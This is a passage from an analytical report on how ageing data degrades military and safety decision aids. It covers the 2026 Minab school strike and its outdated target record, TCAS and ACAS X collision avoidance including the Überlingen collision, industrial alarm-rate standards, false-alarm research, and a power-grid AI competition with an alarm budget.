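The result is about simulators and does not show that a tenth of a second would defeat a real missile. Doyal and colleagues also describe an exercise in which one simulator showed Patriot missiles launching in time against incoming ballistic missiles. The operators of the ballistic missiles did not see the launches until well after their missiles had hit their targets. Crews at real command posts could also disagree about whether a defence had worked if their data were of different ages.

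Thirtyacre (2021), in *The Effects of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Command and Control Latency*, found a more gradual decline in simulated dogfights. He recruited 29 active-duty fighter pilots and analysed results from 28. Each fought a computer-controlled opponent 12 times in a virtual-reality simulator, with six different delays between the pilot's controls and the aircraft's response and two starting speeds, high and low. Pilots scored 1 when they were directly behind the opponent and pointing at it, and −1 when the positions were reversed.

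| Delay (seconds) | Mean score, high speed | Mean score, low speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 1.25 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

With a delay of a quarter of a second, the drop in the pilots' scores was too small to distinguish from chance, but with a delay of 1.25 seconds they lost more than two thirds of their score. In preliminary tests with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, pilots overcorrected so badly that they struggled to control the aircraft, and several hit the ground.

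Thirtyacre delayed the controls rather than the sensor data, but argues that late or inaccurate data would have a similar effect. This is reasonable for a dogfight, because the pilot keeps adjusting to what the aircraft just did, and a delay anywhere in that loop means the pilot sees the result later. It is less convincing for a single decision to fire, which involves no such loop.

Together the two studies show why one rule for old data won't suit every decision. Performance in the dogfights declined gradually, while the missile's success rate fell to zero because the extra error made it miss by more than its fixed kill radius. A designer needs to know which pattern applies before choosing how to handle ageing data.

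### Stamping information with an expiry time

An expiry stamp is a time limit attached to information when it is created. Cursor on Target, the format of MITRE's sample position report, uses one. According to Esri's *TAK Client*, MITRE and the US Air Force developed the format in 2002 to share information about targets, and the Team Awareness Kit, a family of mapping apps, still uses it. Every message must include the time the sender generated it, the time it becomes valid, and the time it goes "stale" and the receiver should no longer consider it valid.

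A compulsory expiry time can still be badly chosen. A sample message in a presentation by MITRE (2004) gives the position of a hostile object on the ground to within 3 metres, and the position becomes stale exactly 24 hours after the start time. That may be cautious for a fixed site, but a vehicle driving at 15 metres a second could be almost 1,300 kilometres away by then. The sample is not evidence of what units do in practice, but a unit that copied a default like this would treat a vehicle's position as current long after the vehicle could have moved away.

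The sender also can't know what each receiver will use the message for. The vehicle's position stays usable for 3.3 seconds for someone aiming a weapon with a 50-metre tolerance and 67 seconds for someone with a 1-kilometre tolerance. It would be better if the sender supplied the time of observation, the measurement error and the type of object, and the receiver's software calculated the expiry time for the decision at hand. The sender's stamp could then serve as an outer limit.

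Cyber defenders face the same problem with threat records, which describe signs of an attack, such as an internet address that attackers have used. *STIX v2.1* (2025), a format from the industry standards body OASIS Open, requires a "valid_from" time for each such record but makes "valid_until" optional. If the producer leaves it out, the record has no expiry time. The much older STIX 1.0 had the same rule, and STIX Project's *ValidTimeType* instructs software to treat a missing end time as infinity.

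Some of these records don't need an end date. One sample in the standard identifies a malicious program by its digital fingerprint, and that exact file will still be malicious in ten years. But an internet address can pass to an innocent business within days, and a record without an end date would then lead defenders to block the wrong party. When a record has no end date, the recipient can't tell whether someone forgot to set one or decided that none was needed.

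In 2017, a participant on an OASIS Open mailing list objected that the end date is only the producer's estimate and "subjective at best." He was right that it is a forecast, whereas the time of the last observation is a fact. But if the producer leaves out the end date, the receiver has to estimate it, usually knowing less about the subject. A good record would include both the end date and the time of the last observation, so that a receiver who doubts the producer's estimate can make another.

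Recommendations need expiry times too. A recommendation should expire as soon as any input that could change it expires or the action can no longer work. On the invented ship, advice to fire a particular interceptor would expire when the track became too old, the crew fired that interceptor at something else, or the missile got too close to intercept.

### Cutting off or fading out

Software can treat expiry as a hard cut-off. Elastic's *Custom Threat Intelligence* describes a security product that assigns a default end date to any threat record that lacks one and shows users only unexpired records. This is simple, but a single default period will be too long for some records and too short for others. A cut-off also exaggerates small differences. With a limit of 3.3 seconds, a vehicle's position is treated as good after 3.2 seconds but disappears after 3.4.

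The bigger danger is that people take an empty space on the map to mean that nothing is there. If a map removes friendly forces whose positions have expired, a soldier may conclude that none are nearby, which is probably the mistake that Bryant and Smith's participants made. Removing an old mark for a roadside bomb could send a patrol over a bomb that is still there. But experience with Blue Force Tracker suggests that people come to distrust a map that keeps every mark forever.

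The display can avoid removing a mark suddenly by fading it as it gets older, or by drawing a circle around it that grows at the object's likely speed. After 10 seconds, the circle around a walking friend would be 14 metres in radius, and a soldier who saw a figure inside it would know that the figure might be the friend. The circle should work better than a general warning because the software calculates how far the friend may have moved, although Bryant and Smith did not test it. After five minutes, however, the circle around a moving vehicle would be 4.5 kilometres in radius, and a few circles that size would cover the whole map. This would accurately reflect what the crew knows but wouldn't help them choose a target.

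Fading alone also relies too much on the operator, who may be in a hurry and approve a strike on a pale mark as readily as on a bright one. It is probably safest to let marks fade on the display and apply the hard cut-off to actions. An expired track would stay visible with its age shown, but the aid would not offer an engagement against it until a sensor detected the object again.

Such a forced re-check must produce a new observation, because a second officer who reads the same database entry adds no information. If the check takes 5 of the 47 seconds that the ship's officer has, the share of late decisions rises from 4.4 to 6.9 percent. Assuming that a late decision and a decision based on old data are equally harmful, the check is worthwhile only if it prevents a serious error in more than about one engagement in 40. It probably wouldn't prevent that many for a radar track that refreshes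 every few seconds. The check is clearly worth the delay before a strike on a building that nobody has looked at for ten years, because the chance of a change is about 18 percent and the target won't move.

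## The Minab school strike and outdated target records

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during lessons. The school was next to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The US target database still listed the school building as part of the base, although a fence had separated the two for about ten years.

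The first strikes in the area came at about 10:45 on a Saturday morning, the start of the Iranian working week, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Satellite images showed at least six precise hits inside the base and another on the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission later concluded that two missiles had struck the school. The missiles seem to have hit where planners aimed them, so the mistake was in the choice of target.

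Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The UN mission counted 157, including 123 children, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). Earlier totals were higher. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165 in March. Iranian state media said that 168 children and 14 teachers had died, a total of 182, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore). A UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died but did not give that as a final count, EconoTimes reports. The prosecutor's and the UN mission's figures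 are probably the most reliable, because they came later and nearly agree.

### What the site looked like and what the records said

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes satellite images from 2013 and 2016, and Newswav describes later ones. The analyst's 2019 note comes from The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

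| Year | The site | US records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The school building and the base share one compound | The database lists the building as military |
| 2016 | A fence separates them, and the school has its own entrance | No correction |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth | No correction |
| 2019 | The building is in use as a school | An analyst notes the changes in a separate tool |
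| 2022–2024 | A wall goes up around a nearby clinic | No correction |
| 2026 | Missiles hit the school | The database still lists the building as military |

The Decoder also cites a *New York Times* report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019 and should already have shown the fence, the second entrance and the play area. The database description would then have been older than the imagery, and anyone glancing at the imagery would have expected to see a base. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that the changes were subtle and that reviewers had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones. A rule requiring newer imagery might therefore not have been enough unless someone also checked that the description was still right.

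### How the old record reached the target list

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the Pentagon with intelligence on foreign forces, maintains the official database of potential targets. The core of that database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its planned replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), should automate much of this work but is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

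At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 recorded them in a tool that wasn't connected to the official database, so the note never reached the commanders.

From the published accounts, the record probably travelled like this:

1. The database entry gave the building's location and described it as a military site.
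2. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, included it in a list of Iranian targets that it had built up over decades.
3. The Maven Smart System drew on these records and recommended the site for the first day of the war.
4. Commanders approved the strike, and the missiles flew to coordinates based on the old information.

Each later step relied on the building's description from the first step. Military lawyers review CENTCOM's list and would have removed a school, but the entry described the building as military.

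According to The Decoder, reviewers examined the building several times without updating the database. In a letter to the defense secretary, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target." Such a review can be worse than none because it can give an old description a recent date.

The New Arab, relaying a CNN report, says that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence. Cohen's sources in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* say that senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The platform evidently let them approve a strike without a new check. A hard cut-off for outdated intelligence would have forced them either to order that check or to leave the school off the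 first day's list.

It is still unclear whether Maven showed the warning to the people who saw its recommendation. The warning may also have been too common to be useful. In Syria in the mid-2010s, target data were sometimes 10 or 20 years old. If half the entries on a list carry the same warning, it does little to help people tell which entries are wrong.

Three other checks could have caught the mistake:

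- **Target vetting.** This optional process tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this process. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a campaign.
- **The last review.** Albergotti's sources said that people normally look over targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can have software compare satellite images for changes. Nobody has established whether they asked for this at Minab.
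- **Civilian-harm specialists.** They did not assess the site, according to Bloomberg's investigation, which linked their absence partly to staff cuts. The Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of that year, as The Intercept (2026) reported.

### People, old data or AI

Much of the coverage repeats a few original reports, mainly by CNN, Bloomberg, the *New York Times* and Semafor. The Decoder credits the *Los Angeles Times* with the story of the 2019 note but writes that the DIA sent its response to Bloomberg, so the newspaper probably republished a Bloomberg article. CNN's sources separately mentioned a surveillance tool whose findings never reached the database, which supports the story. All these reports rely heavily on anonymous sources.

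In a Semafor article published less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti blames people. His sources said that analysts had missed the changes or failed to enter them in the database. They also said that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base was a fixed site that planners had probably selected long before. He thinks AI might have prevented the strike, because an internet search would have turned up the school. But parts of his account are inferences from how the US usually chooses targets, and he describes what "would have" happened more often than what did.

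Bloomberg later reported a larger role for AI. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site and that some CENTCOM staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Crust News, a small and openly partisan site, cites another Bloomberg report that the unpublished review attributes the strike to flawed intelligence, old imagery and over-reliance on AI.

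*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who say that the AI systems in the war largely performed as programmed. At Minab, Maven may have correctly processed a wrong record. But a targeting aid can work as designed and still lead its users to trust old information, especially if it doesn't show how old the information is.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. The error began years before the war, in a database that people had failed to correct. Maven then probably carried it into a list that staff could approve quickly. Commanders had already decided to bypass the warnings. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or launched the attack. Staff might have missed the mistake even if they had assembled the list by hand, because earlier reviewers, working without Maven, had all missed it.

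The US made a similar mistake before Maven existed. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told a House committee that July that the intended target was a Yugoslav military supply office. An officer had used an unsuitable method to estimate the office's location from its street address, and had mistakenly picked the embassy. The databases that should have exposed the error still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. One intelligence officer had doubts about the target, but they never reached anyone senior enough to stop the strike. China rejected the explanation that the bombing was an accident.

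The planners of the Belgrade strike chose a genuine military target but got its location wrong, whereas those in Minab had the right location but a wrong description of the site. In both cases, reviewers checked the target against outdated records, and one person's doubts did not reach the decision-makers. The Pentagon promised after Belgrade to keep its databases current, but the old system was still in use 27 years later.

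### What the Pentagon has not published

As of 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not released its findings, according to O'Connor. The closest thing to an official admission came on 19 May, when Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, testified that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

An officer from outside CENTCOM led the investigation and submitted findings in April. In July a US official told CNN that the delay since April was due to the need to examine failures going back years. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that the report had been nearly finished for months and that senior officials planned to hold it until after the elections on 3 November, which have now passed. President Trump has said that he doubts there can be a conclusive report.

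The military also left out the last of the three phases of its standard damage assessment. Analysts finished the first two within a week of the strike, and their findings indicated that the US was responsible. In the third, the DIA usually reviews all the available imagery and other intelligence, but as of early July nobody had ordered that review. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. The US official said the independent investigation had replaced the third phase.

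According to the same sources, CENTCOM restricted what investigators had learned from interviews to a handful of officers while commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. This secrecy is a practical problem because those commanders may have been relying on other records with the same fault.

In September, the UN mission found that the strike was an indiscriminate attack resulting from a reckless failure to verify the target, according to *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026). The State Department said it did not consider the report credible. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders can't establish who bypassed the warnings, what Maven displayed, or how many other outdated targets US forces struck.

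### Changes since the strike

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, which makes Maven, have made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. CENTCOM has added more publicly available information and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

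These changes address the right problem. The Minab school appeared in Iranian business listings, so a comparison with public sources would probably have flagged it. A civilian site with no online presence would be much harder to catch.

Nobody has published evidence that the changes work. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that introducing Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but it covers Maven as a whole, not the new checks specifically. A direct test would be to run the checks on a list of sites whose true use analysts had established independently, then count how many outdated entries the software caught and how many correct ones it flagged by mistake.

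Both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate matter. Suppose that 180 of 1,000 old records are wrong, as in the invented list in the previous section. If the software catches 90 percent of the wrong records and mistakenly flags 10 percent of the correct ones, it flags 244 records, of which 162 are wrong. Checking the flagged records at half an hour each takes analysts 122 hours, compared with 500 for the whole list. But the software misses 18 wrong records, and staff may trust those more because it has checked them.

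Maven also can't correct the official database. If Maven flags a school and a planner drops the target, the entry will still describe a military site until someone at the DIA changes it, and the next planner may start from the same error.

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged" and that AI that simply copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. He thinks the greatest danger is that nobody checks the results afterwards. The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had scrapped a database of civilian-harm records, which will make such checks harder.

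### How much review a fast campaign allows

A quicker operator would not have prevented the strike on the school, and faster approval would only have made it happen sooner. The building did not move, planners had probably chosen the target well in advance, and the record had been wrong for about ten years.

The pace of the war is a better but still partial explanation. On the first day, US and Israeli forces struck a target about every 86 seconds on average, and nobody can investigate a building in that time. But the military could have done most of that work before the first strike. At half an hour per target, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, which 21 people working 12-hour shifts could complete in two days. Albergotti writes that thousands of people gather intelligence and study images for the US target lists, so finding 21 reviewers should have been possible. They would have needed new images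 or outside sources, though, and half an hour may be too little for a doubtful site.

The other strikes on the Minab base could have gone ahead while someone checked what the remaining building was. Commanders could object that an opening attack depends on surprise, and that a delay gives the enemy time to move ships and missiles. This is a good reason to strike those targets early, but a weak reason to include a building whose record carries a warning.

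Targets that staff find during a war present a different problem. By the end of the first month, 13,000 targets had been struck, about 400 a day after the first day. Information about a newly found target may be only minutes old, but the target may soon leave, so there is little time for review. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review such intelligence is "exceedingly small." A force therefore needs separate rules for long-listed and newly found targets. It can require a new observation before striking a building that has been on a list for years, but for a vehicle that may drive off within minutes, commanders have to decide beforehand how much uncertainty they will accept.

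## Updating advice and alerting the operator

Before the Minab strike, commanders bypassed alerts that prompted them to re-verify outdated intelligence. An alert helps only if the operator notices it, believes it and still has time to act.

An alert about a recommendation should state that a decision is due, how much time remains, and whether the advice has changed and why. On the invented ship, an officer who heard only a tone would have to search the screen for its cause. A message such as "Decide on track 12, 25 seconds left, new interceptor because launcher 1 failed" would take longer to read, but the officer would not have to search.

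A scheduled reminder sounds at a set time, such as when half of the officer's 47 seconds have gone, even if nothing has changed. A change alert sounds only when the advice, or something it depends on, has changed. The timeout that Cruz and colleagues proposed mixes the two, because it notifies the operator when a clock runs out, whether or not the new advice differs from the old. If reminders and change alerts sound alike, an officer who has heard several reminders with nothing new may overlook a change. A silent countdown on the screen avoids this problem by keeping sound for changes.

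### From "Traffic, traffic" to "Descend NOW"

Airliners carry the best-documented system of this kind, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It questions the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio, estimates whether one of them will come too close, and advises the pilot to climb, descend or level off. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), from the European air traffic organisation, gives the sequence and the response it requires from pilots:

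| Message | Timing | Pilot's response |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic advisory: "Traffic, traffic" | 20–48 seconds before closest approach | Look for the other aircraft, but do not manoeuvre |
| Resolution advisory: "Climb, climb" | 15–35 seconds before closest approach | Start within 5 seconds |
| Strengthened advisory: "Increase climb" | At any time after the first advisory | Start within 2.5 seconds |
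| Reversed advisory: "Descend, descend NOW" | Usually at least 5 seconds after the first advisory | Start within 2.5 seconds |
| Weakened advisory: "Level off" | At least 10 seconds after the first advisory | Return to level flight |

The traffic advisory gives the pilot time to prepare. Most traffic advisories never lead to a resolution advisory, and a pilot who manoeuvred in response to a traffic advisory alone could create a conflict.

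*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how TCAS chooses a resolution advisory in two steps. TCAS first predicts the result of a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond, and normally picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then picks the mildest advisory in that direction that gives enough separation. It repeats the assessment every second.

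The 5 seconds matter because an aircraft takes time to gain height. Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude, between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, and only one has TCAS. At that altitude, TCAS typically gives the advisory 25 seconds before closest approach and aims for 350 feet of separation. A pilot who starts after 5 seconds, accelerates upwards at the required quarter of *g* and then climbs at 1,500 feet a minute gains about 460 feet. A pilot who starts after 10 seconds gains about 336 feet, which is slightly below the 350-foot target.

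A reversal is much harder to carry out. Suppose the first aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet a minute when TCAS issues a descend command instead, 12 seconds before closest approach. At closest approach, a pilot who reacted in 2.5 seconds, with the sharper acceleration required for reversals, is only 58 feet below the height at which the command came, while one who took 5 seconds is still 67 feet above it. A reversal can save the aircraft only if the pilot responds faster than to the original advice, which is presumably why TCAS adds an urgent "NOW".

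TCAS does not announce how many seconds remain or why it has changed its advice. This suits a pilot who must obey at once, but the ship's officer has to judge whether the advice is right and needs to know both.

### How often pilots follow the advice

For *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022), EUROCONTROL measured compliance from radar recordings over core Europe. According to its later guide, pilots were correctly following 55 percent of initial resolution advisories after 8 seconds and 54 percent after 12. In the other cases, pilots responded too weakly, too strongly, in the wrong direction or not at all. The analysis excluded advisories that lasted less than 8 seconds or required no manoeuvre.

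*TCAS Needs Your Help!*, by the pilots' and controllers' federations IFALPA and IFATCA, reports worse results from the same EUROCONTROL research, with pilots following only 38 percent of advisories correctly and flying in the opposite direction in 34 percent. EUROCONTROL used two methods, and the 55 percent figure comes from the one that allows for the time a descending aircraft needs to begin climbing. This allowance probably explains much of the gap. Radar data can arrive up to three seconds late and misstate an aircraft's vertical speed, so neither figure is exact.

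Pilots seem to follow changed advice less often. *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*, a press report reposted by 50SKYSHADES, cites an earlier EUROCONTROL analysis of some 800 incidents. Crews responded improperly to about a quarter of warnings, but to 36 percent of follow-up alerts. The report does not explain the increase, and the change of advice may not be the only cause. Pilots have less time to respond to a follow-up, and those who mishandled the first advisory may be more likely to receive one.

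Unclear wording caused some of the wrong responses. TCAS used to announce "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" when a pilot needed to climb or descend more slowly. Learmount describes an Airbus A319 pilot who responded by climbing much faster and nearly collided with another aircraft (*Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts*). EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) lists such unintended opposite responses among the reasons for a new version of the software. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains in its booklet on that version that the message became "Level-Off, Level-Off" to make the required action clearer. A decision aid should likewise announce "hold fire" rather than "review engagement status".

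Pilots also disregard advisories because they believe they can see the other aircraft, or because a controller has told them something else. EUROCONTROL warns that a pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft. On some Airbus models, the autopilot can fly the advisory, which avoids slow or incorrect handling.

Despite these failures, TCAS prevents many collisions. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which it cut the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft had it, and about 62 when both had it and both crews responded. Much of that benefit comes from the second crew's cooperation.

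### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter, both carrying TCAS, approached each other at the same altitude over southern Germany. They collided, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigators. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* lists 69 deaths on the airliner and two on the freighter.

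Learmount gives the intervals between the instructions in another article, based on the flight recorders and air traffic control tapes:

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller orders the Tu-154 to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tu-154 to climb and the 757 to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to the Tu-154 |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tu-154 to increase its climb |
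| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tu-154's crew had begun to descend when TCAS told them to climb. One pilot pointed out that it said "climb", and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his order to descend, which may have confirmed their choice. The 757's crew, who had followed TCAS at once, were also descending, but they reported this by radio only after the controller had repeated his order.

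*T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* notes that the two TCAS units had coordinated their advice. That advice would have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it. The controller's order would also have separated them if the 757 had stayed level. The aircraft collided because the 757's crew followed TCAS, the Tu-154's crew followed the controller, and the controller did not know what TCAS had advised. The Tu-154's crew would not have known which to obey even with more data or a faster computer.

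According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, investigators found that international regulations on responding to collision-avoidance advisories were ambiguous and that countries interpreted them differently. The investigators also criticised the Swiss air traffic service for its controller training and safety management.

The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now requires pilots to follow the advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. ICAO (2022), the UN's aviation agency, reminds states that pilots must avoid manoeuvring against an advisory, and that a controller must not try to change the aircraft's path after a pilot reports one. Until the pilot makes that report, the controller may not know about the advisory. Some countries remove most of this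 delay by sending the advisory automatically to the controller's screen.

TCAS could in principle have helped by reversing its advice once both aircraft were descending, but it strengthened both advisories instead. EUROCONTROL later listed flawed reversal logic as another reason for version 7.1, and the FAA's booklet says the new version improved reversals when two aircraft follow each other up or down.

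### Putting a cost on alerts and reversals

TCAS follows a long list of rules, and engineers found it hard to remove unnecessary alerts without weakening protection elsewhere. Its successor, ACAS X, assigns a numerical penalty to each possible outcome. A collision carries the largest penalty, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory each carries a much smaller one.

ACAS X's designers use dynamic programming to calculate the best action in advance, working backwards from the possible collision. For each combination of altitude difference, vertical speeds, current advisory and time remaining, a computer estimates what might happen next and adds up the expected penalties for each action. It stores the results in a table. In flight, ACAS X estimates where the aircraft are, looks up the penalties and picks the action with the lowest expected penalty. Katz and colleagues describe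 the method in detail.

Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a collision, 10 for a first advisory and 100 for a reversal. These values are invented; the real ones came from extensive tuning. A reversal is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a collision by more than one percentage point. Now suppose another aircraft is at nearly the same altitude and equally likely to go up or down. Advising the pilot immediately adds 10 points plus a 50 percent chance of a 100-point reversal, for an expected penalty of 60. Waiting until the other aircraft's direction is clear adds 10 points plus the penalty for the extra collision risk, so waiting is better if it raises the chance of a collision by less than half a percentage point.

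ACAS X waits in such cases. It also stays silent when a collision is so close that neither climbing nor descending would help. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) adds that the system stays silent when no collision threatens, to avoid distracting the pilot.

The calculation also allows for slow pilots. TCAS assumes a fixed 5-second delay, while ACAS X's designers used a geometric distribution, in which a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of starting in each second. If that chance is one in five, the average delay is 5 seconds, but about a third of pilots have still not started after 5 seconds. Advice that works only if the pilot responds promptly therefore scores lower.

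In European simulations covering 12 million flight hours, the airliner version of ACAS X issued 638 resolution advisories, compared with 1,624 for TCAS. EUROCONTROL reports that this version also reduced the remaining collision risk by 16 to 24 percent when pilots followed the advice, and by about 47 percent when one pilot did not. On another set of encounters, *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that reversals fell from 1,029 to 556.

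ACAS X was slightly less effective than TCAS at some altitudes when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. In encounters with unequipped aircraft, it failed to give a traffic advisory at least 5 seconds before the resolution advisory in 104 cases, compared with 71 for TCAS. Waiting for better information can therefore leave the pilot less time to prepare.

A missile-defence aid could use the same method, but it would be harder to agree on the penalties for bad outcomes. Both pilots want to avoid a collision, whereas a navy would have to assign one penalty to shooting down an airliner and another to losing the ship. Aviation also has decades of radar recordings from which to model encounters, and no comparable data exist for missile attacks.

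### How many alarms an operator can handle

Control-room operators in refineries and power plants receive alarms all day, whereas a pilot may go years without a resolution advisory. The usual limits on these alarms come from three documents: ISA-18.2, an American standard; IEC 62682, its international counterpart; and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of industrial equipment users.

The standards reserve the word "alarm" for a signal that requires a timely response. If the operator has nothing to do, the message belongs in a log. Engineers have to work out how long the operator has to prevent the consequence for each alarm, because the standards do not set one response time for all alarms. If that is less time than the operator needs, the plant needs an automatic safeguard or an earlier alarm.

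The standards give alarm rates for each operator. An average of about one alarm every 10 minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and about two every 10 minutes is the most an operator can manage over a long period. More than 10 in 10 minutes is an alarm flood, and operators should be in a flood less than 1 percent of the time. EEMUA 191 warns that operators will probably stop using the alarm system if more than 100 alarms arrive in the 10 minutes after a major disturbance.

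In the 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, a flood of 275 alarms reached the operators. That was one every 2.4 seconds on average, too fast for anyone to read and judge each one.

These limits rest mostly on industrial experience and suit processes that change over minutes. A navy cannot use them to work out how many alerts a watch officer can handle in a 75-second engagement. But a raid of 20 missiles that set off 20 separate alerts within a minute would clearly be a flood. One alert for the raid, with a list of tracks in order of urgency, would be easier to use.

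### What false alarms do to responses

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when real threats are rare. Suppose the ship's aid examines 1,000 tracks, of which two are hostile. It flags both, along with 1 percent of the others. The officer gets about 12 alerts, and about 10 of them are false.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted participants' work on a demanding task with alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. About 90 percent of participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true. If 75 percent of alarms are true, someone who responds this way and can't tell which are false would ignore about a quarter of the true ones.

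False alarms can also slow the responses people do make. In a 1995 laboratory study, Getty, Swets and colleagues found that people reacted more slowly to warnings that were less likely to be true. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, combined 20 studies and estimated that an aid that is right less than about 70 percent of the time is worse than no aid. That threshold is an average across quite different tasks, so designers should not treat it as a safe minimum.

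Professionals may cope with false alerts better than these experiments suggest. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 conflict alerts at five US air traffic control centres, of which a little under half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored more true ones or responded later. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded because they were already watching the aircraft on radar. A watch officer with only a few seconds of radar data has no such earlier view to check an alert against.

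Telling operators to obey every alert is therefore only a partial solution. EUROCONTROL gives pilots this instruction because pilots cannot judge in time whether an advisory is unnecessary, and because an unnecessary climb usually does little harm. An officer who fired on all 12 alerts would shoot down ten harmless aircraft. For the officer, it would be better to reduce false alarms or use an early alert that leads only to a check.

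### An alarm budget for the power grid

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that scored AI agents partly on the number and timing of their alarms. Each agent runs a simulated electricity grid, where it switches lines, reconnects substations and changes power production to prevent overloads. A simulated opponent disconnects a line about once a day. The run ends in failure if the agent can no longer meet all demand.

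The agent can warn a human operator that it may fail, but each alarm uses one point from an "attention budget". The budget holds at most three points and regains 1.5 a day. With a full budget, the agent can therefore send three alarms in a row, but then has to wait about 16 hours to send another.

An alarm counts only if it comes between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. A later one leaves the operator too little time to study the problem, and an earlier one is too vague. The ideal is 35 minutes. For a valid alarm, the paper gives the formula

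*score = 100 × (1 − |35 − minutes of warning| / 25) × area factor*

The area factor is 1 if the alarm identifies the correct area of the grid, out of three, and 0.67 otherwise. A run without failure scores 100, and a failure without a valid alarm scores −200. The alarm score makes up 30 percent of the total, and the cost of running the grid makes up the rest.

The two best agents each survived 16 of 24 week-long runs. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. In six of the other seven failures, the alarm came only 10 minutes ahead, which was too late, often because an attack on a major line had caused a sudden collapse. In the seventh, the agent raised an alarm 75 minutes ahead and then ran out of budget.

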